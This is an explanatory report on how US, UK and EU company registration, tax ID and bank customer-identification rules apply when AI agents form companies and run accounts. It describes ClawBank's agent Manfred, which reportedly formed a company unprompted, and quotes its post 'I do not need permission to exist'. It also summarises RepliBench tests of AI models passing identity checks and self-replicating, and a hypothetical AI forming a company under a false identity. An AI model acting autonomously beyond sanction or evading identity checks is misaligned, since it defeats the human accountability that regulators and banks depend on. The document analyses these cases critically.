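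Forming an LLC requires even less disclosure. An "authorized person", who may again be a company, signs a certificate of formation that has to state only the LLC's name, registered office and registered agent. The members can run the business themselves or appoint managers, and Delaware allows a company to be a member or a manager. If the caterer formed a Delaware LLC, her name might not appear anywhere on the public record.

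Both kinds of company need a registered agent, a person or firm at a Delaware address that accepts lawsuits and official letters and passes them on. The agent can be a company, but state law requires each corporation or LLC to give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive these communications.

This contact is the only human whom state law requires every Delaware LLC to name. The contact can be an employee or someone else the company designates, and does not have to be an owner or manager. The agent keeps the contact's details, which do not appear on the public register. A creditor can serve a lawsuit on the agent without knowing who the contact is. Being the contact does not make anyone liable for the company's debts.

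Registered agents also vary widely. ICIJ's *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*, an investigation by a network of journalists, describes Wyoming agents including a municipal court judge and the majority whip of the state House. One agent represented more than 250 companies from a camper parked at a crossroads north of Cheyenne. An agent's name on a filing shows where to send papers, but it is poor evidence that anyone has checked the company.

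State registries can also hold false records. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme that altered or invented records in the state's business registry. The ring then opened accounts at about 30 financial institutions in the names of businesses that were owed payments. Anyone who checks a company against a state registry should therefore check when the entry last changed and confirm the change through contact details they already had.

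### The federal tax number and its responsible party

After forming a company in a US state, the founder usually applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, for an employer identification number (EIN). The company uses this nine-digit number to file tax returns, pay staff and open a bank account. An EIN does not create a company or license it to trade, but for many LLCs the application is the first document that has to name a human who controls the business.

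That human is the "responsible party". The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) define this as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, or exercises ultimate effective control over it. The responsible party must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. The IRS introduced this restriction in May 2019, according to Mondaq's *The responsible party changes effective May 2019*. A company must report any change of responsible party within 60 days.

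A nominee does not qualify as the responsible party. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes a nominee as someone with limited authority to act while an entity is being formed and little or no control over its assets. If a formation service's employee signed the caterer's state papers, the tax form should name the caterer as the responsible party, not the employee.

The IRS does only a limited check of this human's identity. Applicants give the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and IRS staff instructions explain what to do when the name and number do not match. Separate instructions for telephone staff say that the online system cannot issue an EIN if the responsible party has died. The IRS therefore checks that the human exists in its records but, unlike the UK check, does not confirm that the applicant is that human. Someone who has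 no US tax number and is not eligible for one can enter "foreign" instead, which leaves no number to match. The IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2026) brought staff guidance into line with this rule in March.

A human also has to sign the application. The IRS's *Form SS-4* (2025) ends with a declaration "under penalties of perjury" that the application is true, correct and complete, and the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that the signatory must be an individual with authority to bind the entity. An applicant can authorize someone else to receive the number and answer questions about the form, but that person must also be a named individual, and their authority ends once the IRS has issued the number. Software can fill in the whole form, but it cannot sign it or be the person authorized to receive the number.

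The IRS issues only one Employer Identification Number (EIN) per responsible party per day. Software could prepare the papers for a thousand companies in an afternoon, but if they all named the same person as the responsible party, getting their EINs would take nearly three years.

A false statement on the form can be a crime, and the IRS can pursue individuals for payroll taxes that they were responsible for paying over and deliberately did not pay. Being named on the form as the responsible party does not make a person liable for the company's other debts. Outsiders cannot look up a company's responsible party, but a supplier or lender can ask the company for a copy of its signed application.

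### Online formation in the European Union

Under a 2019 directive, founders anywhere in the European Union can form at least one type of private limited company entirely online. They identify themselves electronically, and officials may require a meeting in person only in particular cases, such as when they suspect a false identity. Member states set the other rules. Germany lets founders of a GmbH, its standard private company, appear before a notary by video. A GmbH's managing directors must be human, while a French simplified joint-stock company can have another company as its president. A directive adopted in December 2024 will require every member state to check a new company's documents before registering it. In 2026, the European Commission proposed an optional form of company, EU Inc., that founders could register online within 48 hours. When founders never meet an official, there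 is little to check apart from their electronic identity, so the reliability of company formation in the EU increasingly depends on how carefully that identity was issued.

### Manfred, the AI agent said to have formed a company

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. In *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, Griffin (2026) quotes developer Justice Conder as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". Griffin also reports that Manfred had an employer identification number (EIN), an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post from an X account in the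 agent's name that said, "I do not need permission to exist". According to JBizNews, ClawBank said that nobody had directly instructed the agent to form a company.

All of this comes from the agent's maker or from posts in the agent's name. Some retellings went further. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, claims that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the IRS website. Neither ClawBank's announcement nor the existence of an EIN proves that.

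ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, so Ohio's rules apply. Under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16*, "one or more persons" must execute an LLC's articles of organization. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.01 Limited liability company definitions* (2021) defines a person as an individual, an entity, a trust, a government and so on. It also lists the kinds of organisation that count as entities, and software is not among them. A human or an existing organisation, such as a company belonging to the developer, must therefore have executed the articles.

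Manfred could still have completed the filing. Ohio's definition of signing, like UETA's, lets software attach the signature as long as a person intends to adopt it. That person would most likely be whoever set up the agent and let it file. If no person intended to adopt the signature, nobody validly executed the articles. It is less clear whether that would undo the company, since under Ohio law an LLC is formed when the secretary of state files its articles.

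Under an Ohio provision reproduced by FindLaw, an organizer whom no prospective member has authorised holds a member's authority until the LLC admits its first member. If ClawBank's account is right and nobody asked for the company, this rule would give control of it to the human or firm that signed the articles, which may be more power than the signer expected.

The articles must also name a statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, and include an acceptance signed by that agent. The agent must be an individual who lives in Ohio or a business with an address there. So a second person must agree to serve as agent, unless the organizer fills both roles.

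To get Manfred a tax number, Form SS-4 had to name a human as the responsible party, and an individual had to sign it under penalties of perjury. As a BlockEden.xyz post notes, either ClawBank named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred was not the controller on record, or the form contained statements that the IRS would regard as inaccurate. According to the post, ClawBank had not explained which was the case.

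The first explanation is much more likely. If it is right, an AI agent completed the forms for a company that the law connects to a human in the ordinary way. That is notable automation, but it gave Manfred no legal status. The articles on file with Ohio's secretary of state and the signed SS-4 would show which people were behind the company, and would be better evidence than anything the agent posted.

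Delaware officials had considered the same possibility a year earlier. At a meeting of the state's AI commission around the end of July 2025, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said that agentic AI probably could not be used to start an LLC, because of the various "human touches" in Delaware's corporate governance policies. She also asked whether the state should allow it. GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports the remark but does not specify which touches she meant. The most likely ones are the authorised signatory and the registered agent's human contact.

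The remark seems right about who may legally form an LLC, although the signatory can be a company, but it has not held up as a prediction about paperwork. Meow, a San Francisco startup, lets an AI agent form a company, obtain an EIN and open a business bank account, according to the Miami Herald. In Meow's walkthrough, *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Anthropic's AI model Claude obtains a Delaware LLC through the state's online filing system and then applies to the IRS. A human founder answers the questions, and a separate service has already verified the identity of the LLC's owner.

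The walkthrough is promotional, but it is consistent with the law. A human supplied the identity and the software did the filing. If the human had been missing, Delaware's own requirements would have revealed little, because the state does not verify the signatory or the contact. The tax form and the bank's checks are more likely to expose the absence. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Delaware proposal that goes further than the secretary's question and would give an AI agent its own legal entity under state supervision.

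## Opening a bank account

Every bank account has a holder, either a human or a company, and anti-money-laundering rules require the bank to verify the holder's identity. Neither Delaware nor the IRS checks a founder's identity against a document, so the bank is often the first to do so for a new American company.

These rules all derive from FATF's Recommendation 10, which prohibits anonymous accounts. It requires banks to verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent sources, take reasonable steps to verify the beneficial owner's identity, understand what the account is for, and monitor how the customer uses it. A bank that cannot do this should refuse or close the account and consider reporting a suspicion. FATF's interpretive note adds that a bank should check the identity and authority of anyone who claims to act for the customer. American rules give this check less weight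 than British and EU rules do, which matters when software handles the application.

### An individual's account in the United States

In the US, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires a bank to obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. An American must give a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number. A foreigner can instead give the number of a passport or of another government document with a photograph or similar safeguard.

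The bank must then verify the customer's identity, but it may do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can look at an unexpired passport or driving licence, compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, or check references with other banks. These procedures need only give the bank a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. The bank must also check whether the customer is on federal lists of known or suspected terrorists.

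The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes. If it relied on a passport or licence, it only has to record a description, such as the document's type and number, and keep that for five years from the day it made the record. An investigator may therefore find no copy of the document, and if the account has been open for ten years, the bank may have discarded the description too.

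Under the rule's definition, if an individual opens an account for someone without legal capacity, such as a child, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the individual is the customer. An AI system is not a legal person either, so by the same logic, a human who opens an account for an AI agent to use is the bank's customer, whatever name they give the account.

### A company's account in the United States

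For a company, the bank collects a name, a physical business address and a taxpayer number, and can verify them with documents such as certified articles of incorporation. These documents show that the company exists, and for many years banks could stop there. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes most anti-money-laundering rules, decided that this let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) added a second rule to prevent this, and banks have had to follow it since May 2018.

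Under that rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the bank must identify every human who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other entities. It must also identify one human with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, such as its chief executive. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that federal bank examiners use, puts the total at one to five people. If ten friends own the catering company equally, nobody reaches 25%, but the bank still needs the name of whoever runs the company.

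The individual who opens the account for the company provides the information and must certify that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Software can fill in the form, but the rule requires an individual to certify the information.

The bank must verify the identity of each individual named. It may rely on the customer's statement that these individuals own or control the company, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. A bank can therefore hold a copy of a genuine driving licence and still have the wrong person recorded as owner. A supplier who learns that a company has a US bank account can reasonably infer that a bank has checked someone's identity, but would need to ask separately who owns the company.

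The bank does not always have to identify everyone who can use the account. It must have procedures for identifying people with authority over a company's account, including signatories, but only for cases where it sees a risk and cannot verify the company in the usual ways. Many banks ask for signatories' documents anyway. A purchasing program with its own login is even further outside these checks, because the program has no identity to verify and the employee who set it up may not be a signatory.

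Some customers are exempt from the ownership check, including companies listed on US stock exchanges, regulated banks and state-regulated insurers. Nonprofit corporations need to name only the human in control. Loans to buy equipment are also exempt if the lender pays the seller directly. If the catering company finances its van this way, the lender may not have to ask who owns the company, although a bank must still identify the company itself.

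### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The text of the customer identification rule has not changed since 2020, but regulators have granted an exemption from part of it. OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes an order of 27 June 2025 that lets banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party. On 31 July, the Federal Reserve did the same for the banks it supervises, according to Orrick's *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers* (2025). The bank must still have the number before opening the account. When a bank uses a third party, the applicant doesn't have to type in the number, so the bank doesn't learn whether the applicant knows it.

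Banks used to have to identify a company's owners each time it opened an account. Under a FinCEN order, they now have to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they learn something that casts doubt on the information they have, or when their own risk procedures require it. The order took effect on 13 February 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government.

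If the caterer sells her company and the buyer opens a savings account for it at the same bank, the bank's records may still list the caterer as owner unless something prompts the bank to ask again who owns the company. Anyone who relies on a bank's records therefore needs to know when the bank last confirmed the owners, as well as when it opened the latest account.

On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two other changes in the proposal. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The IRS issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The rule would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk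 factors justify it.

Both changes carry out President Trump's Executive Order 14406, which aims to address financial risks that it attributes to unlawful immigration. WilmerHale welcomes the permanent relief because it sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, but warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may scrutinise banks' reasons for asking about immigration. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, supports the proposal. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. None of the three changes would require a bank to check that a named owner really owns the company.

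The White House's executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, also told the Treasury and bank regulators to consider strengthening the customer identification rule within 180 days. The November proposal does not change that rule. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, points out that the administration has meanwhile eliminated most reporting of company owners to the government. Bank files are now among the few records likely to identify an American company's owner.

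### People who act for the customer in the UK and the EU

In the United Kingdom, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a bank to identify and verify a company and its beneficial owners. If someone claims to act for the company, the bank must also verify their authority, identify them, and verify their identity using a source independent of both them and the company. An accountant therefore cannot open an account for a client's company just by knowing its details.

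EU directives already contain a similar requirement. From 10 July 2027, a directly applicable law, Regulation 2024/1624, will take their place. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) presents it as the answer to rules that had diverged among the 27 member states. The regulation requires banks to identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" and to verify that person's identity and authority (European Union, 2024). Under Article 22, *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (European Union, 2024), banks must collect all of a natural person's names, their place and full date of birth, and their nationalities.

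| What a bank must find out about a company | United States | United Kingdom | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Humans with 25% or more | Humans with more than 25%, or control by other means | Humans with 25% or more, or control by other means |
| If there is no such owner | The human in control, whom the bank always identifies | The senior person who manages the company | The senior managing officials |
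| Whoever applies for the company | An individual certifies the owners | Identity and authority | Identity and authority |

An AI agent has no birthplace or nationality, and it is not a person who could claim to act for anybody. The most sensible reading of the rule is that when software submits an application, the bank should identify and check the human or company that authorised the software to apply. If the bank treated the application as coming directly from the company, it would have nobody whose authority it could check, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

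Even among humans, it is unclear who counts as a person acting for the customer. AMAFI, a French association of financial-market firms, complained during a consultation that the draft technical standards did not clarify this. A large company may have hundreds of employees who can instruct its bank. Software agents add a difficulty, because the engineer who connects one to the account may have no authority to bind the company.

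### What happens after the account opens

Banks keep checking customers for as long as the account is open. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* explains that identifying customers does not by itself satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. A US bank must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting it, and must not tell the customer about the report. In the UK, banks report suspicious activity to the National Crime Agency, and warning the customer can be a crime.

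A US bank must also have written procedures for customers whose identity it cannot verify. These should describe when to refuse an account, how far the customer can use it while the checks continue, when to close it and when to file a report. British law is stricter and forbids a bank that cannot complete its checks from opening the account or carrying out transactions through it. The bank must also end any existing relationship with the customer.

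If the catering company usually pays a dozen local suppliers and its purchasing agent starts paying a hundred firms abroad, the bank may ask for an explanation. Monitoring can therefore get a human involved again in an account that software runs from day to day. But an AI agent can also answer the bank's emails, so a careful bank would phone the owner whose identity it verified, at the number it has on file.

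Banks enforce government rules at their own expense, deciding whom to accept as customers and monitoring what they do. A bank earns little from one small company and can lose a great deal by keeping a criminal as a customer, so it has good reason to refuse doubtful cases. As a result, honest customers sometimes lose their accounts, and they may never learn why because reports of suspicious activity are secret.

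In July 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the online bank Monzo £21,091,300 for weak controls against financial crime between October 2018 and August 2020. Monzo had grown quickly and accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. In August 2020 the FCA barred it from taking on high-risk customers, but it signed up more than 34,000 of them by June 2022.

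Monzo had collected an address from each of these customers, but an address is of little use if nobody checks whether the customer could plausibly live there. The fine was for the bank's own failures and did not make it liable for its customers' debts.

In the United States, FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to focus enforcement on serious failures. The fact sheet from FinCEN (2026) separates the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme from its day-to-day operation. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that a bank with a properly designed programme would face enforcement or significant supervisory action only for a significant or systemic failure to operate it. Wrongly identifying one customer would rarely meet that threshold. The change could make banks less inclined to drop harmless customers, but it would weaken their incentive to examine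 each application closely.

### Forged identities and remote checks

Many customers now open accounts on their phones by photographing an identity document and then their own face. The bank or its supplier must decide whether the document is genuine, whether the face matches it and whether a live human is holding the phone. AI-generated images have made all three judgements harder.

In November 2024, FinCEN warned that since 2023 banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio produced by AI. Many of the reports involved false identity documents used to get past customer checks. The reports cover only cases a bank noticed, so they do not show how many forgeries succeeded. Identity fraud was already common before these tools spread. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million reports filed in 2021, 42% of the year's total, concerned identity in some way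 and involved $212 billion in suspicious activity.

In a 2023 laboratory test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 82 programs meant to detect when someone presents a false face to a camera. Some detected two or three types of deception, but none detected every type. Banks usually combine such software with other evidence, so their onboarding systems may do better than any program in the test. But image generators have improved a great deal since 2023.

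In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests that examines, among other things, whether AI models can pass identity checks on their own. Models struggled with the checks that financial and computing services make on new customers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported that success on its wider set of self-replication tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Those tasks include simplified identity checks and many others, so the 60% is not a pass rate for identity checks alone.

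The institute thought that the models of the time were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world undetected. Today's models are considerably more capable, so a bank would be unwise to rely on those results. A photograph and a selfie are still useful evidence, but they better connect an application to a real human when the bank can compare them with something the applicant did not supply.

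On 30 September 2026, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, issued the final draft of its standards for checking customers. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) cover which independent sources a bank may use and what features an electronic identity must have. According to *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026), they set common rules for documents, eIDAS credentials and other remote methods. The EBF, which represents European banks, had asked that its members be allowed to keep their existing remote tools until the newest eIDAS credentials are fully available.

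Under the European Union regulation, a bank can also require higher-risk customers to make their first payment from an account in their own name at another bank with equally strict checks. Such an account is harder to forge than a picture, but its value as evidence depends on how well the other bank checked the customer.

### Meow's accounts for AI agents

Meow added company formation to its banking service for AI agents on 28 May 2026. Its chief executive announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that "each agent can run its own LLC". Meow's posts are its own claims about its product, but they describe the process in enough detail to compare it with the law.

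A second post, Arvanaghi (2026), *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, sets out the steps. The agent signs up with a business email address and reads the passcode that Meow sends there. It takes the company's details from the formation papers and tax letter, fills in the application and supplies information about the owners. It then sends the human owner a link to Plaid, a financial technology firm that verifies identities. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi says this takes about five minutes. Once Plaid confirms the owner's identity, Meow gives the agent access to the account.

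By default, the agent can see the account and prepare payments, but a human must approve each one. Customers can choose to let the agent pay without approval. Meow is not a bank. Arvanaghi names Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank as the providers of the banking services, so the legal duty to know the customer falls on them. The banks can have another firm carry out the checks but remain responsible for them.

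The account must belong to a natural or legal person, in this case the LLC. A human must in turn control the LLC, because the bank has to identify someone who does. Plaid checks that human's identity, if the service works as Arvanaghi describes. The check does not make the human liable for what the agent does with the money, since the LLC is the account holder and owes its own debts.

Arvanaghi calls identity verification the only step that requires a human. This omits the certification of ownership details, which the due diligence rule requires from the individual who opens the account. The owner may well certify them while applying, for instance by accepting an on-screen declaration, but the posts do not mention it. Someone reviewing such an account should ask for a record of who certified the details and when, because an agent may have copied them correctly from company papers that can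 themselves be wrong.

Meow also encourages customers to form many companies. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, recommends a separate LLC for each agent that earns money, with a parent company owning them all. Crawford argues that one advantage is that a customer harmed by one agent could normally claim only the assets of that agent's LLC, as long as the owner keeps the companies' money and records separate. Businesses have long used subsidiaries this way. But the bank may have verified a wealthy owner while the LLC that the injured customer can claim against has almost nothing in its account.

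The same human could be behind dozens of these accounts. The bank has to look through the parent company to find that human, so its records should show the connection if all the accounts are at the same bank. Crawford also says that new LLCs can be set up one after another, in 15 minutes each. That is doubtful for a single owner, because Meow requires a tax number for each LLC and the IRS issues only one per responsible party per day.

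If ClawBank's agent Manfred has an insured US bank account, as its maker reported, the bank should have identified a human in the same way. But software can hold the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet like Manfred's without a bank or other provider, so nobody checks who controls the wallet when it is created. Checks happen when the money passes through a regulated business. Under the EU regulation, cryptocurrency firms will have to assess the risks of transfers to and from such wallets and take measures such as identifying the person at the other end. In the United States, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposes identification requirements for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

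## Working out and reporting who owns or controls a company

Banks must identify the humans who own or control a company that wants an account, and many governments require the company to report those humans to a register. Both duties rest on FATF's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer and a natural person for whom someone else carries out a transaction. Thomson Reuters' *Beneficial owner*, an entry from the rulebook of Bahrain's central bank, follows this wording and specifies that only a natural person can be an ultimate beneficial owner. A company can have several beneficial owners. The definition includes the word "ultimately" because a company's shareholder may be another company, in which case the search must continue until it reaches humans.

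FATF's Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal persons, requires countries to give their authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date ownership information. The FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, explains that adequate information identifies both the human who owns or controls the company and how they do so. FATF tightened the recommendation in 2022. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) says a public body should hold the information in a register, unless the country has another mechanism that gives the authorities efficient access.

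Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of others, and sets no percentage threshold. The beneficial owners are the settlor who provided the property, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with effective control. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) helps countries apply the recommendation. If a family trust holds 30% of a company, the European Union's new regulation will treat the trust's beneficial owners as the company's, so one shareholding can give the company half a dozen beneficial owners.

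### Shares, other control, then a senior manager

*Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) describes FATF's three-step procedure for companies. Andres Knobel is the lead researcher on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy. The bank first looks for anyone who holds 25% of the shares. If it finds nobody, or doubts that the shareholders control the company, it looks for a human who controls it by other means. If that fails, it records a senior manager.

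The threshold is a compromise, since someone with a quarter of the shares can usually be outvoted. Its exact wording also matters. If four friends each own exactly 25% of the catering company, all four meet the EU test of "25% or more", but none meets the UK test of "more than 25%".

Control by other means is harder to find because it may not appear in the list of shareholders. Knobel, in *Beneficial ownership definitions*, criticises most definitions for relying on ownership or voting thresholds when people can control a company without any shares. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) gives examples such as a founder who has sold most of her shares but whose advice the majority shareholders almost always follow when they vote, and someone outside the board who regularly directs what a large part of it does. A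 right to take certain decisions alone, such as adopting the business plan or dismissing the chief executive, also counts, even if its holder never uses it.

Under the guidance, a company's lawyers, accountants, lenders and suppliers do not normally count as controlling it, because advising a company or trading with it is not the same as running it. They can count if their role goes well beyond what is usual.

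The new EU regulation changes the order of the search, because a company will have to look for control by other means at the same time as ownership. Finding a shareholder with 30% therefore does not end the search. Signs of control by other means include vetoes attached to shares, power over how the company distributes its profits, family relationships and nominee arrangements.

A company reports its senior managers only as a last resort, and recording them does not make them owners. The regulation requires the company to state that it has no beneficial owner, or could not determine one, and to explain why. The company then gives the details of its senior managing officials, meaning its executive directors and the people responsible for its daily management. Anyone reading a record of beneficial owners should check whether a person is listed because of shares, other control or only a management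 position.

### Three worked examples

Different methods of calculating ownership can give different answers for the same company. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that EU member states have calculated indirect ownership inconsistently, a problem the regulation is meant to end. The table applies the EU and UK rules to three simple structures, assuming that every share carries one vote and that nobody has a side agreement.

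| Who owns company Y | EU regulation | UK register |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 60% of X, which has 45% of Y | Ana is a beneficial owner | Ana has significant control, but Y reports X instead if X is a UK company |
| Ben has 40% of X, which has all of Y | Ben is a beneficial owner | Y reports X if X is a UK company, and possibly nobody if X is foreign |
| Five people have 20% of Y each | No beneficial owner, so Y gives its senior managers' details | No person with significant control |

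The basic EU method multiplies the percentages along a chain. Ana's indirect share of Y is 60% × 45% = 27%, which is above the threshold. If she had shares in Y through a second chain, the company would add the two results.

However, Article 54 of the regulation replaces the multiplication where one link in a chain is a controlling stake and another is only an ownership interest, as in Ana's case. With 60% of X she can outvote everyone else there, so in practice she decides how X uses its whole 45% of Y. She is a beneficial owner of Y because she controls a company that owns at least 25% of it. If she had 51% of X and X had 30% of Y, multiplication would give only 15.3%, but Article 54 would still make her a beneficial owner.

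Under *References to people with significant control over a company*, part of a schedule to the UK's Companies Act 2006, someone holds shares indirectly only through a company in which they have a majority stake. A majority stake usually means a majority of the votes, but it can also mean the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or actual dominant influence. Ana has a majority stake in X, so UK law treats her as holding X's entire 45%, without multiplying it by her share of X.

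Her name may still be missing from Y's entry on the UK register. If X is a UK company that reports its own owners, Y reports X as a "relevant legal entity" and Ana appears in X's entry, so a searcher has to look up X as well. The *Guide to people with significant control* by RPC, a London law firm, explains that an owner who holds their whole interest through such an entity is not registrable for the company below it.

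The EU and UK rules give different results for Ben. The EU method gives him an indirect stake in Y of 0.40 × 1.00 = 40%, and Article 54 leads to the same result because he has an ownership interest in X, which controls Y. Under UK law, 40% of X is not a majority stake, so Ben holds none of Y's shares indirectly, although X owns all of them.

If X is a UK company, Y reports X, and X reports Ben because he has more than 25% of it. If X is an unlisted overseas company that does not report its owners in the UK, Y cannot record X as a relevant legal entity, and Ben's shares do not make him registrable. Y might then correctly report that nobody has significant control over it, unless Ben or someone else in fact directs the business. A foreign parent company is therefore a good reason to ask for a full ownership chart.

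In the third structure, nobody reaches 25% or has control. The EU regulation requires Y to provide the statement and the senior managers' details. The UK register has no such fallback. Under the government's guidance, even a sole director is not a person with significant control just for holding that post. Y therefore reports that it has no person with significant control, although its directors' names still appear elsewhere on the public record.

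The result would change if the five were not independent. Under UK law, if two of them agreed to use their votes together, each would count as holding 40%. The EU regulation similarly covers a majority of votes shared by people acting in concert. It also lets the Commission set a lower threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for kinds of company with a greater risk of money laundering. At 15%, all five would qualify. The Commission has until July 2029 to assess whether a lower threshold is needed.

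### If software makes every decision

Software cannot be a beneficial owner, because the definition covers only natural persons. The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (Knobel, 2025) distinguishes four possible situations. In the first, a human controls a company but uses AI to invent a false identity for the registration papers. In the second, a human uses AI to set up many companies automatically. In the third, a human registers a company and then lets AI control it. In the fourth, AI both registers and controls a company, with no human involved.

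Knobel sees little new in the first two, since people already use nominees and form companies in bulk to sell later. Even a company with no human shareholders is an old problem. Suppose John sets up company A, which sets up company B, and John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, so tracing the shares never leads to a person. But John still runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so the second step of the search should find him.

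That step becomes difficult if John hands those tasks to an AI system whose decisions even its developers cannot reliably predict, explain or control. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for such a system could not reasonably count as controlling the company, although the law might simply treat ownership as enough. Knobel does not see the same difficulty with a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, because whoever set the prices is still in control.

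If the catering company let an AI agent run everything, the founder who owns all its shares would still be its beneficial owner under EU and UK rules. Both treat ownership and control as alternatives, so her shares are enough, however little she decides. She would probably also have control, because the EU test is whether someone could impose decisions, and rights count under the UK guidance even if they are unused. A sole shareholder can normally replace the board, and a new board can switch the software off.

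The supplier of the software might qualify too. The UK definition normally excludes suppliers, but one whose system takes every decision for a customer is hardly an ordinary supplier. If its managers could change those decisions, there is a good case for treating them as having significant influence. The case is much weaker if the supplier only sells access to a general-purpose model and never sees what the catering company does with it.

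If a company had five equal owners and an AI agent in charge, no one would be its beneficial owner through shares, and perhaps no one would be through other control. Under the EU fallback, the company would report its executives' names instead, though they might only approve what the software proposes. The record would be correct but less useful, because it would not show how the company makes its decisions.

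In Knobel's fourth and hardest situation, someone asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to form a company, perhaps under a false identity. The person who gave the instruction may own no shares and may not know that the company exists. Knobel would widen the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who gains from the company, especially financially. Colombia already takes account of rights to receive dividends. Under this wider definition, registers might have to record bank accounts, assets and payments as well as passports.

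The EU regulation includes a partial benefit test, since its definition of an ownership interest covers a right to 25% or more of the profits. The UK guidance does not require a person with control to seek economic gain. A broader benefit test would help find a human who receives a company's money without holding its shares. It would need a threshold or a list of exceptions, because employees, landlords and lenders also receive money from a company. It would not help if the software spent everything it earned on computing power, because the only people paid would be ordinary suppliers.

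Three months later, Knobel described a case in which looking for who benefits from a company might identify nobody. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an AI agent told to design the most appealing shoe decides to test its shoes' appeal by selling them, for which it needs a company. Knobel proposes that every company should have at least one accountable human, and that someone should check for that human when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. A definition of beneficial ownership can't ensure that a company has such a human, because it can only identify one who is already there.

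### The US register and its reversal

Before 2024, most American companies did not have to tell the federal government who owned them, apart from naming a responsible party to the tax authority. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, was meant to change this. It requires a company to report the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of each individual who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. It exempts listed companies, banks and many larger businesses, which already report to regulators or are easier to trace.

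FinCEN's rule under the Act took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. The rule counted senior officers as having substantial control, so even a company with five equal owners had someone to name. New companies also had to name their "company applicants", the individuals who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. Such a report would have identified the human responsible for the filing for a company like the one the AI agent Manfred is said to have formed.

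The database was mainly for law enforcement. Banks could use it with the customer's consent, but it was never public, so a van dealer could not have looked up the catering company's owner.

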